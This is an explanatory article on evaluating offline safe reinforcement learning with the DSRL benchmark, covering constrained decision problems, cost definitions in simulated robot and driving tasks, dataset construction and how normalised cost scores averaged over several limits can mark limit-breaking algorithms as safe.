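# Evaluating offline reinforcement learning in simulation by reward and unsafe cost

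## Learning from recorded data under a safety limit

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from recorded data alone. The program must do its task well while keeping unsafe events under a chosen limit. Researchers usually test the trained program in a simulator, where they total its task reward and its unsafe events separately. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the test bed that most papers use. It contains 38 simulated tasks with recorded data for each.

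### Trial and error

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller, observes the state of its surroundings at each time step, takes an action, and receives the next state and a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a rollout is the process of running a policy through an episode in a simulator. The reward return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training consists of trying actions, seeing which ones led to high returns, and adjusting the network to make those actions more likely.

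A small robot on a flat floor will serve as the example from here on. It earns one unit of reward each time it reaches a goal, and then a new goal appears somewhere else. Some circular patches of floor are hazard zones. They don't block the robot, but every time step that it spends inside one adds one unit of cost. This is a simplified version of the Goal task in Safety Gym, the suite of simulated environments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built for research on agents that learn under safety constraints. (Their robot also collects small rewards for moving towards the goal.)

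An untrained robot drives around more or less at random, so it discovers hazards by driving into them. This is harmless in a simulator, but OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* suite (2019) gives the example of a factory arm that flails at the start of its training while people work nearby.

### A fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded steps, without taking any actions itself. Each step consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as one example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Many treatment histories are available, with the physician's decisions as the actions, but nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

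A useful policy must act differently from the recorded behavior, but the data don't show what would happen if it did. Suppose every recorded robot passed a certain hazard zone on the left. The learner may estimate that passing on the right is quicker. That may be true, or there may be a second hazard on that side. If there were, a robot that learns by trial would go right, incur some cost and correct its estimate, whereas an offline learner can't test the route and so never corrects the mistake.

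Distributional shift occurs when the policy reaches states or takes actions that the data do not cover, where its estimates are unreliable. It arises partly because the policy leads to new states and partly because the learner searches for high returns. If the learner picks whichever action has the highest estimated value, then among unrecorded actions it will tend to pick the ones whose value it has overestimated.

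Levine and colleagues use a result on imitation to show how badly such errors can accumulate. In this easy case, every recorded state is labelled with the best action, and the policy only has to copy it. Let ε be the policy's probability of choosing a wrong action in states like the recorded ones, and H the number of steps in an episode. The best possible upper bound on the expected number of mistakes then grows as H²ε. It grows with the square of H because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps and may lead the policy to states unlike the recorded ones, where it can keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode. If the learner could run its own policy and be told the best action in the states it reached, the bound would grow only as Hε.

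If ε is 0.001 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the maximum in DSRL's version of the Goal task, Hε is one mistake and H²ε is 1,000. A bound of H²ε then guarantees nothing, because a policy can't make more than 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps. This is a worst case for plain imitation, not a forecast for any particular algorithm, but it explains why researchers put so much effort into keeping offline methods close to the data.

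### A limit on cost

So far the robot has only a reward to maximise. The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. The constrained version adds a cost function, which assigns a non-negative cost to each step, and a cost limit κ. (The general form allows several costs, each with a limit of its own. DSRL uses one.)

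Write π for a policy and τ for the record of one episode. R(τ) is the reward return and C(τ) the cost return, which is the plain sum of the costs over the episode. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward return among those whose average cost return is at or below κ. Both averages cover all the episodes that the policy might produce, including those with lucky or unlucky starting positions. In the offline version, the learner has to solve this from the dataset, which records a reward and a cost for each step.

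Suppose three policies are on offer for the robot, with these invented averages per episode:

| Policy | Reward return (goals reached) | Cost return (steps in hazard zones) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at each goal | 20 | 60 |
| Go around most hazards | 14 | 15 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

With κ = 10, only the parked robot is acceptable. With κ = 20, the careful robot is the best of the three, and with κ = 60, the reckless one is.

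### Why reward and cost stay apart

Ray and colleagues argue against subtracting a penalty from the reward and maximising a single number, r − λc, where λ is the weight on the cost c, although this would be simpler. Their main reason is that a designer cannot tell which λ will give the desired level of safety, or check a guess, before running the learning algorithm. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything.

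With the table's returns and λ = 0.1, the reckless driver scores 14 and the careful one 12.5, so training favours recklessness. At λ = 1, which seems a sensible exchange of one goal for one hazard step, the careful driver scores −1 and the parked robot scores highest, with 0. The careful driver scores highest only when λ is between about 0.13 and 0.93. This range is calculated from the returns of finished policies, which the designer does not have at the start.

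With a constraint, the designer instead specifies the acceptable outcome, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces it. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

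Another objection in the 2019 paper is that a fixed penalty does nothing for safety during training. This hardly matters offline, because the learner takes no actions while it trains. But choosing λ is harder offline, because the designer can't see hazard visits accumulate during training, as an online designer would with a badly set λ, and has no sign of the problem until someone runs the policy.

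A further reason, according to Ray and colleagues, is that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. The limit κ marks that point. Below it, the constrained problem ranks policies by reward alone, so a robot with 15 hazard steps and 14 goals ranks above one with 5 hazard steps and 13 goals. That ranking seems right when the hazard is something like wear on the wheels, but wrong when it is a person standing in the robot's path. To protect the person, the designer would have to set κ = 0, which forbids every unsafe step because costs are never negative.

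A broader objection to constraints is that they only move the specification problem, because someone still has to write the cost function, and an error there produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward would. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions can be learned from human feedback, just as reward functions can, and that a rule against striking humans carries over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling widgets is of little use for anything else. They call the supposed advantages of constraints a conjecture, which is fair because nothing in the formalism guarantees that the cost function counts the right events.

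### The algorithms that papers compare

Many constrained methods find the price λ automatically. They raise it while the estimated cost return is above κ and lower it when the estimate falls below. These are Lagrangian methods, after the Lagrange multipliers of constrained optimisation. Several of the others depend on what researchers call a Q-function, a learned estimate of how much reward or cost will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The DSRL paper compares seven algorithms, and their names recur throughout the field:

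- BC-All is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, on the whole dataset, safe and unsafe episodes alike.
- BC-Safe is behaviour cloning on only those episodes whose cost return is within the limit.
- CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) is a sequence model that chooses each action from the recent history, the reward still wanted and the cost still allowed.
- BCQ-Lag combines BCQ, an offline Q-learning method that chooses among actions resembling the recorded ones, with a Lagrangian penalty on cost.
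- BEAR-Lag adds the same penalty to BEAR, which keeps its policy close to the data by a different measure of distance.
- CPQ (Constraints Penalized Q-learning) uses deliberately pessimistic cost estimates, so that actions unlike the data count as unsafe.
- COptiDICE reweights the recorded steps to resemble what the best policy within the limit would encounter, and learns its policy from the reweighted data.

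The two cloning methods are baselines. A more complex algorithm that can't beat BC-Safe offers little beyond copying the safe part of the data.

CDT, from *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), starts each episode with a target reward return and a cost budget equal to κ. After every step it subtracts the reward and cost the agent has just received, so a robot that began with a budget of 20 and has spent 12 steps in hazard zones acts on a remaining budget of 8. This lets a user change κ without retraining, which the benchmark's other constrained methods cannot do. *CORMA* (2026), a paper on problems with several constraints, calls this scheme "traditional CDT".

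A user can also make an impossible request, such as 25 goals on a budget of 20 when no recorded episode comes near that. CDT therefore adds copies of good, safe episodes to the training data and labels each copy with an impossible request. This trains the model to give up reward rather than exceed the budget. On the five tasks in the 2023 paper, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the limit with this step and 1.54 times without it.

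The other constrained methods mostly failed on those tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the need for accurate cost estimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an error in the estimated return may do no harm if it is about the same for every policy, because only the ranking of policies matters. Distributional shift produces uneven errors, which distort the ranking. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, since the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit, κ. If the robot's true average cost is 24 and the learner estimates 18, the algorithm treats a limit of 20 as satisfied and relaxes the penalty. Overestimating the cost makes the robot too cautious. CPQ showed both problems in the 2023 experiments. Its cost was zero on a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, and 9.67 times the limit on the same task with a drone. The team that invented CDT also ran this comparison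 and later built DSRL, so the competing methods' scores depend partly on how well that team implemented and tuned them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

DSRL's dataset for the easier Goal task with the simplest robot contains 2,022 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, with cost returns as high as 100. To build it, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe-learning algorithms in the simulator under many different cost limits and recorded the resulting episodes. They then pooled the episodes and removed some of those with nearly identical pairs of reward and cost returns.

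An offline algorithm then trains a policy using these records and a cost limit, without access to the simulator. The researchers freeze the trained policy and test it in the simulator. In each episode, the simulator places goals and hazards at random, and the policy drives, receiving a reward and a cost at every step. The benchmark sums the rewards and costs separately for each episode, then averages these totals over 20 episodes per trained policy.

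In five such rollouts, the careful driver in the example might reach 13, 15, 14, 16 and 12 goals and spend 3, 0, 31, 12 and 29 steps in hazard zones. The averages are 14 goals and 15 steps. Since 15 is below κ = 20, the policy counts as safe, even though two of the episodes went over 20. Researchers then rescale both averages so that readers can compare tasks.

Evaluating offline reinforcement learning in simulation has become routine. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), for instance, runs its experiments on DSRL, a benchmark it calls well established. This is still an odd way to evaluate offline learning, which is meant for cases where trying out actions is dangerous or expensive, because both the data and the scores come from trying out actions in a simulator. The benchmark's makers state that they also used rollouts to tune the algorithms' settings.

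Evaluating policies in simulation is reasonable because a simulated robot that enters a hazard zone harms nobody. Rollouts also measure the reward and cost returns directly, whereas judging a policy from the records alone would require another estimate exposed to distributional shift. Simulation also gives every algorithm the same test.

A user without a simulator, like the hospital with its treatment histories, cannot repeat this test. A user with a simulator good enough to trust could train a policy in it by ordinary trial and error instead of relying on recorded data. Levine and colleagues made a related observation in 2020, when they took the popularity of training in simulation and transferring to real machines as a sign that offline methods were not yet good enough. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to fall short wherever people are involved. The DSRL paper expresses the hope that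 applications will move to real domains and real data. Until they do, a policy's safety score depends on which events a simulator's programmers chose to count.

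## How simulated tasks and their datasets define unsafe behaviour

DSRL takes 21 of its 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (the successor to Safety Gym), nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive, and eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym. Each simulator has its own list of events that incur a cost. Events not on the list incur none, even if they would be dangerous with a real machine.

### What triggers a cost

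Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym has five kinds of object that can make a robot's behaviour count as unsafe, including the hazard zones of the running example. Vases are small blocks that represent fragile things and move when the robot hits them. Pillars are rigid and fixed in place. Gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to avoid. Buttons appear in a task where the robot must press whichever one is lit, and pressing any other incurs a cost.

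*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on physics software that is still maintained, and added robots and tasks. Some of the new tasks reward simulated bodies for running forward under a speed limit. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) gathered tasks from earlier papers into a suite that runs on the free physics engine PyBullet. DSRL uses two of its four tasks. Liu and colleagues list three sources of cost for MetaDrive.

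| Simulator | Tasks in DSRL | Events that incur a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Goal, Button, Push (12 tasks) | Entering a hazard zone, touching or moving a vase, touching a pillar, pressing a wrong button, touching a moving object |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Circle (4) | Leaving the permitted region |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Velocity (5) | Exceeding a speed limit |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Run (4) | Crossing a side boundary, exceeding a speed limit |
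| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Circle (4) | Leaving the permitted region |
| MetaDrive | Driving (9) | Collision, leaving the road, speeding |

The same event can count as a violation in one task but not in another. In Safety Gym's easier Goal task, the robot can hit a vase at no cost, and in the easier Push task, where it pushes a box to a goal, it can hit a pillar at no cost. Hitting these objects does incur a cost in the harder versions. Ray and colleagues say their environments are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but are not exact simulations of them.

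Some definitions are also ambiguous. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns the most reward by following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted region. Ji and colleagues define the cost as the result of crossing the wall from the inside to the outside, which could mean one unit per crossing. DSRL's data suggest that the robot instead incurs a cost for every step it spends outside. One of its Circle datasets contains a cost return of 400 in an episode of at most 500 steps. A robot can't cross a wall outwards more than 250 times in 500 steps, so crossings alone couldn't produce that total if no step costs more than 1.

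### One unit per unsafe step

At every step, Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object and a combined cost. A user can set the combined cost to be either a sum or a simple indicator of whether anything unsafe happened. The benchmark tasks use the indicator:

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one counted event happens at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

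The cost return is then the number of steps on which something unsafe happened. Suppose one robot in the harder Goal task spends ten steps just inside the edge of a hazard zone, another spends ten steps driving through the middle, and a third does the same while pushing a vase. All three have a cost return of 10, because the indicator doesn't measure how far a robot strayed into the zone, how hard it hit something, or whether two unsafe things happened at once.

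The DSRL datasets also don't record what caused a cost. According to the *DSRL* code repository, each dataset stores the observation, action, next observation, reward, whether and how the episode ended, and a single number for the cost at every step. A learner would have to work out from the observations whether a cost of 1 came from a wrong button or a hazard zone. A user who wanted to allow 20 steps in hazard zones but no wrong buttons couldn't express that with DSRL's single cost and single limit.

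There is a reasonable case for the plain count. Giving a vase a weight of 5 and a hazard step a weight of 1 would bring back the problem of deciding how much one outcome counts against another, which constraints were supposed to avoid. Ray and colleagues also argue that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. This is plausible when every unit comes from the same kind of hazard zone, but much less so for MetaDrive, which adds collisions and moments of speeding to the same total.

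A newer benchmark grades some of its costs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, make the cost of a round hazard zone proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{r}\right),$$

where d is the robot's distance from the centre of the zone and r is the zone's radius. The cost is zero at the edge and highest at the centre. With a weight of 1, ten steps at nine-tenths of the radius cost 1 in total, and ten steps at a fifth of the radius cost 8. Under the indicator, both would cost 10. Other costs in *CRAX* are still all-or-nothing, including those for leaving the permitted region and, by default, for speeding. The graded version measures depth, which is only a stand-in for harm, and the severity of violations needs measures of its own, which a later section covers.

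*CRAX* also has a task in which falling over incurs a cost, whereas in DSRL's Velocity tasks only speeding does. A fall in the Velocity tasks can end the episode, and the dataset records it as the reason the episode ended, separately from the cost. A robot that runs too fast and falls at step 50 has a cost return of at most 50, while one that runs too fast and stays upright can accumulate several hundred. The robot that falls therefore counts as safer by the cost measure, although it also earns less reward because it has fewer steps.

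### Harms that nobody coded

One objection to constraints is that they only move the specification problem elsewhere, and it applies to every entry in the table of costs. As Ray and colleagues present it, critics expect hand-written safety rules to fail by leaving out some unsafe behaviour or by accidentally encouraging a harmful one.

The vase in the easier Goal task, which adds no cost when hit, can illustrate both. The task's designers left it out of the cost on purpose, but the effect is the same as if they had forgotten it. A robot that smashes the vase in every episode gets the same cost return as one that never touches it. If the only quick way around a hazard zone leads through the vase, the cost function favours smashing it, because even a single step in the hazard zone would add cost. *CRAX* has a similar gap in its version of Push, where the box can pass through hazard zones without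 adding cost because only the robot's own contact with them counts.

Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions can come from human feedback. They add that splitting a specification into things to do and things not to do gives the learner useful information about the structure of the problem. Because algorithms that exploit such structure generally need less data, Ray and colleagues expect safety rules to be easier to learn in this form. They see constraints as compatible with research on learning goals from human data, not as a substitute for it.

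This answers the critics for future systems but not for the benchmarks, where programmers wrote all the cost rules by hand. A low cost return in DSRL shows that a policy avoided the coded events. That is still worth testing, because an algorithm that can't keep a simple count of hazard steps below a limit is unlikely to do better with a richer definition of harm.

DeepMind researchers published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tasks, in 2017. Ray and colleagues describe it as using an observable reward function for the objective and a hidden performance function to check whether the agent reaches that objective safely. In a grid version of the Goal task, the reward might count goals, while the hidden function also subtracts points for a broken vase. An agent that broke the vase would then get full reward but a poor performance score, and the researcher could see from the difference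 that the reward leaves something out.

DSRL has no second score of this kind. The same cost function labels the training data and scores the finished policy, so comparing the two can't reveal a harm that the function omits. Someone has to write the gridworlds' hidden function too, so it can catch an agent that exploits a gap its author already knows about, but not a harm that the author overlooked. The gridworlds also test whether an agent can act safely without a signal for what counts as unsafe, whereas DSRL provides that signal and tests whether the agent can keep its total cost under a limit.

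### Recording the datasets

The cost function defines what counts as unsafe, but an offline learner has data only on the unsafe behaviour that was recorded. Liu and colleagues produced most of their recordings with seven online algorithms, four of them Lagrangian. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit while training each policy, so a policy might start out cautious and become more reckless as the limit rose, with the behaviour in between also recorded. They also kept the policies' actions fairly random throughout training, because a policy whose actions become too predictable early on can't adapt when the limit changes.

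To get varied driving data, Liu and colleagues instead used the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based driving program, and changed how aggressively it drove. Each of the nine driving datasets has 1,000 episodes.

Liu and colleagues used a density filter to remove near-duplicate episodes. They ran it during collection as well as afterwards, since storing every episode would have used too much memory. Over 75,000 episodes remain, spread more evenly across combinations of reward and cost than the raw recordings were. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raw episodes show careful driving and 100 show reckless driving. If the filter removes 800 of the careful ones, a policy that copies the whole dataset will learn from equal numbers of each. So the cost of a policy trained by plain copying depends partly on how the benchmark's makers set the filter.

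Liu and colleagues concede that some of the deleted episodes may not have been redundant, since two robots can reach 14 goals with 15 hazard steps by different routes. Records from a real operation would probably look more like the raw data. A hospital's files, for example, mostly show ordinary practice, with few cases of extreme caution or recklessness.

The tasks also differ a good deal in length and in how much cost the recordings contain:

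| Task | Simulator | Maximum steps | Highest recorded cost return | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, ball | Bullet-Safety-Gym | 100 | 80 | 940 |
| Run, car | Bullet-Safety-Gym | 200 | 40 | 651 |
| Circle, car | Bullet-Safety-Gym | 300 | 100 | 1,450 |
| Circle, car, harder | Safety-Gymnasium | 500 | 400 | 940 |
| Goal, point robot, easier | Safety-Gymnasium | 1,000 | 100 | 2,022 |
| Button, car, harder | Safety-Gymnasium | 1,000 | 300 | 3,755 |
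| Driving, medium roads (each) | MetaDrive | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The same cost limit means something different in each row. With κ = 20, the ball in the Run task can spend a fifth of a full-length episode in violation and still count as safe, whereas the robot in the Goal task can spend only a fiftieth. Gronauer's version of Run had episodes of 250 steps for the ball and 500 for the car, but Liu and colleagues cut these to 100 and 200, so a limit set for the original task doesn't carry over to theirs.

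The car's Run dataset also shows how little a task may test. No recorded episode has a cost above 40, the highest limit that Liu and colleagues use in this suite, so at that limit the dataset contains no unsafe behaviour to avoid. BC-All, which copies every episode, had an average cost of 0.33 times the limit on this task across three limits.

### Lucky episodes

Researchers usually inspect such a dataset with a cost-reward plot. Each dot is an episode, with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its reward return on the vertical axis. Widely scattered dots mean the learner has many different outcomes to learn from. The upper edge of the cloud shows the highest reward recorded at each level of cost.

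In the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Velocity tasks, this edge clearly rises from left to right, so the best recorded rewards came with more cost. Most of the driving tasks show a similar rise. The Goal, Button and Push tasks do not, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to their random layouts. Some starting positions, which they call "lucky", have nothing between the robot and the goal, so the robot can drive straight there and collect a high reward without any cost.

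A lucky episode is weak evidence about the policy that produced it. The reckless driver from the running example averages 60 hazard steps, but it may have none in a clear layout, and that episode then looks better than any of the careful driver's. Averaging over many episodes removes this effect. Liu and colleagues report that the policies they trained for data collection do show the trade-off between reward and cost, because they evaluated each policy over several layouts.

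An offline learner trains on individual episodes. BC-Safe selects episodes by their cost return, so it can't distinguish those in which the robot drove carefully from those in which its path happened to be clear. The learned policy may still be safe, because the robot's sensors show where the hazards are and driving straight ahead is the right action when nothing is in the way. But episodes with a clear path contain no examples of going around a hazard.

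CDT may be more exposed to this problem because its user asks for both high reward and low cost, and many of the episodes with both in these datasets were lucky. Consistent with this, CDT's average cost was above the limit on all eight Goal and Button tasks, but on none of the five Velocity tasks, where chance plays a smaller part. BC-Safe, which isn't asked for high reward, stayed within the limit on seven of the same eight tasks and earned less reward on all of them. The Push tasks fit this explanation less well, because CDT stayed within the limit on three of the four even though their layouts are also random. Liu and colleagues say that CDT struggles in highly random environments, but they didn't test whether lucky episodes are the reason.

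### Altering the data

DSRL includes optional filters that make a dataset worse in a controlled way. Liu and colleagues ran three sets of experiments with these filters and averaged the results separately over the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

In the first experiment, the algorithms were trained on varying fractions of the episodes. Most incurred more cost when they had less data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT still performed well with little data.

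They then removed episodes based on their rewards and costs. To make what they call a "tempting" dataset, they deleted episodes with costs in the lower half of the range and rewards in the upper half. In the running example, this would delete the careful driver and leave the parked robot and the reckless one. The learner would still see high rewards, but only in episodes with high costs. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, policies trained on tempting data usually had both higher rewards and higher costs. Deleting high-reward episodes from the upper half of the cost range had the opposite effect and tended to make the policies safer.

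The same algorithm can therefore produce a safer or a more dangerous policy depending on which episodes remain in the dataset after filtering. Real records can form a tempting dataset even if nobody filters them, as when all of a company's fast drivers have been reckless.

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues falsified 0, 1, 5 or 10% of the high-cost episodes by changing their totals to show a high reward and a cost below the limit. Unlike lucky episodes, which really were safe, these episodes show the robot driving through hazards but are labelled as successes. Several algorithms did much worse with such data. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ lost a substantial amount of reward and also incurred more cost.

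Averages over a whole suite do not show which tasks caused these changes, and the experiments left out the driving tasks. The results still show that a safety score depends on both the algorithm and the dataset.

### The same task in two simulators

A score also depends on details of the simulator that have little to do with safety. Circle exists in both Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, and Liu and colleagues call the two definitions almost identical. In each, the robot earns reward by moving quickly around a circle and incurs a cost outside a permitted region. Both suites have a version with a car, on which the algorithms had these average costs, as multiples of the limit:

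| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium (easier version) | Bullet-Safety-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| BC-Safe | 1.38 | 0.84 |
| CDT | 1.73 | 0.95 |
| BCQ-Lag | 5.25 | 1.89 |
| BEAR-Lag | 5.46 | 2.18 |
| CPQ | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| COptiDICE | 5.72 | 3.14 |

All seven methods exceed the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium, but three of them stay within it in Bullet-Safety-Gym. CDT is one of the three, so a researcher who tested it in only one simulator would call it safe or unsafe at this task depending on which simulator they used.

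Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's tasks having more steps per episode and less simulated time per step. The car's episodes last up to 500 steps in Safety-Gymnasium and up to 300 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Longer episodes give a policy more chances to drift away from the recorded states. Shorter steps also raise the cost of the same violation, because the simulator counts unsafe steps rather than seconds. One second outside the boundary adds a cost of 10 when a step lasts a tenth of a second and 50 when it lasts a fiftieth.

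The cost limits don't seem to be responsible. Liu and colleagues used higher limits in Safety-Gymnasium than in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and the limits are similar as a share of the maximum episode length, averaging about 9% and 8% respectively.

Episode length can't be the whole explanation either. Episodes last 500 steps in both Safety-Gymnasium's easier Circle task with the point robot and Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle task with the four-legged ant. BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ all stayed within the cost limit with the point robot, but CDT's average cost with the ant was 1.78 times the limit. The robot clearly matters, and the two cars have different designs. Safety Gym's car has two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, while Gronauer modelled his on a four-wheeled racing car with simplified steering control. The physics engines and recorded episodes differ as well. Separating these causes would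 require varying the step length in one simulator while keeping the robot and the total simulated time fixed, and Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

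## How reward and unsafe cost become two scores

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, which differ in reward units and episode length. DSRL therefore converts the two averages from each test into a normalised reward and a normalised cost. It scales the reward by task-specific constants but the cost by the limit the researcher chooses. This difference causes many of the difficulties in comparing published results.

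### The two formulas

Let M be a task and R_π the average reward return of a policy π over its test episodes. Liu and colleagues define the normalised reward as

$$R_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}(M)}{r_{\max}(M)-r_{\min}(M)},$$

where r_min(M) and r_max(M) are the lowest and highest reward returns on record for the task. The *DSRL* code contains one such pair for each task. A policy whose average equals the lowest recorded return scores 0, and one whose average equals the highest scores 1.

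With C_π for the policy's average cost return and κ for the cost limit, the normalised cost is

$$C_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

When the limit κ is 0, ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For any other limit, ε is 0 and the formula becomes C_π/κ.

The careful driver from the running example averages 14 goals and 15 hazard steps. If the minimum and maximum constants for its task are 0 and 25 goals, its normalised reward is 14/25 = 0.56. (The maximum comes from a single episode, so it can be higher than the reckless driver's average of 20.) At a limit of 20 hazard steps, its normalised cost is 15/20 = 0.75, which is below 1, so the driver counts as safe.

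The formula doesn't require the episode behind r_max to have been safe, so the reward score isn't a percentage of what a safe policy could achieve. A score of 0.56 may be the best possible within the cost limit. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. In Liu and colleagues' results, BCQ-Lag scored 1.05 on one Velocity task and BEAR-Lag scored −1.01 on another.

At κ = 0, the cost score depends on the choice of ε. A policy that averages two unsafe steps scores 3 if ε is 1 and 21 if ε is 0.1. A policy with no unsafe steps scores exactly 1 in both cases. DSRL's results table counts a score as safe only if it is below 1. Taken literally, that rule would fail every policy at κ = 0, even one with no unsafe steps. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a score of exactly 1 as safe. DSRL's own experiments don't include a limit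 of 0.

The formulas differ slightly in the 2023 preprint of the DSRL paper, where Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward score by 100 and used ε for every κ, not only κ = 0. Neither change matters much. With ε = 1, an average cost of 30 at a limit of 20 gives 31/21, or about 1.48, instead of 1.5, and adding ε to both the numerator and denominator never moves a score from one side of 1 to the other. The preprint's table leaves out the factor of 100, so a reward of 0.65 there means the same as in the journal version.

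### The same behaviour at different limits

Because the limit is the denominator of the cost score, a change of limit changes the score even if the robot does exactly what it did before. The table gives the scores of two of the invented drivers at four limits:

| Driver | Normalised reward | Cost at κ = 10 | κ = 20 | κ = 40 | κ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (15 hazard steps) | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
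| Reckless (60 hazard steps) | 0.80 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The reckless driver under a cost limit of 80 has the same cost score as the careful driver under a limit of 20, because each has used 75% of the limit. But the reckless driver spends four times as long in hazard zones.

An advantage of this scaling is that, in every task, a score of 1 means the policy has exactly used up its limit. But a lower cost score means fewer unsafe steps only if the limit is the same. Chemingui and colleagues tested their method, O3SRL, which repeatedly trains on the reward minus a penalty for cost and adjusts the size of the penalty between rounds. On the Run task with a drone, its normalised cost was 0.68 at a limit of 5, 0.41 at a limit of 20 and 0.44 at a limit of 40. Multiplying each score by its limit gives about 3, 8 and 18 unsafe steps. When the limit rose from 5 to 20, the score fell by two fifths,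 but the drone's unsafe steps more than doubled.

The limit used for scoring is also separate from training. In the DSRL software, the user sets a target cost and then calls a function that returns both normalised scores for an episode. A researcher can therefore score one finished policy against any limit, for example to see how it would fare under stricter rules. This also makes a published cost score hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with it.

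The reward scale stays fixed because Liu and colleagues tied it to the task rather than to the dataset. Their optional filters can delete the best episodes from a dataset, and a scale based on the remaining ones would shift. If a filter removed every episode with more than 16 goals and 16 became the maximum, the careful driver's score would rise from 0.56 to 0.875 without any change in its driving. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the maximum and minimum as those observed in the dataset, so reward scores from an altered dataset aren't comparable with scores from the full one.

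### One average over three limits

Earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning usually tested agents at a single cost limit. Liu and colleagues used three per task to test whether an algorithm could handle both strict and lenient limits. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. Low limits are harder because the dataset contains few episodes that satisfy them and many high-reward episodes that don't. Testing more limits would have been impractical because every method except CDT and plain cloning must be retrained for each one.

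At each limit, they trained with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, such as the neural network's starting weights, so different seeds produce somewhat different policies from the same data. They tested each final policy in 20 episodes. An algorithm's result on one task therefore covers 3 limits × 3 seeds × 20 episodes = 180 episodes, and the published cost is the average of their normalised scores. For a method that must be retrained for each limit, this average combines nine separate policies, so the safe label applies to the algorithm rather than to any single policy that could be installed in a robot.

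The averaging can also hide a broken limit. Suppose a robot averages 30 hazard steps whatever the limit. Its normalised costs are

$$\frac{30}{20}=1.5,\qquad \frac{30}{40}=0.75,\qquad \frac{30}{80}=0.375,$$

and their average is 0.875. This is below 1, so the algorithm gets the safe label even though it exceeded the strictest limit by half.

For any algorithm whose average cost C stays the same at all three limits, the published score is

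$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)=\frac{7C}{240}.$$

This reaches 1 when C is about 34.3, the harmonic mean of the three limits. An algorithm that ignores the limit can therefore spend 34 steps in hazard zones and still count as safe, although the strictest limit is 20. For the suites with limits of 10, 20 and 40, the threshold is about 17.1. Such an algorithm meets the strictest limit only if its published score is about 0.58 or less.

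BC-All is one such algorithm, because it never receives a limit. On the easier Goal task with the simplest robot, its published cost score is 0.95, or about 33 hazard steps per episode. That is over the limit of 20, but DSRL's table still marks BC-All as safe on this task. BC-All is marked safe on seven of the 38 tasks, and on four of those its cost score is above 0.58, though only narrowly on one.

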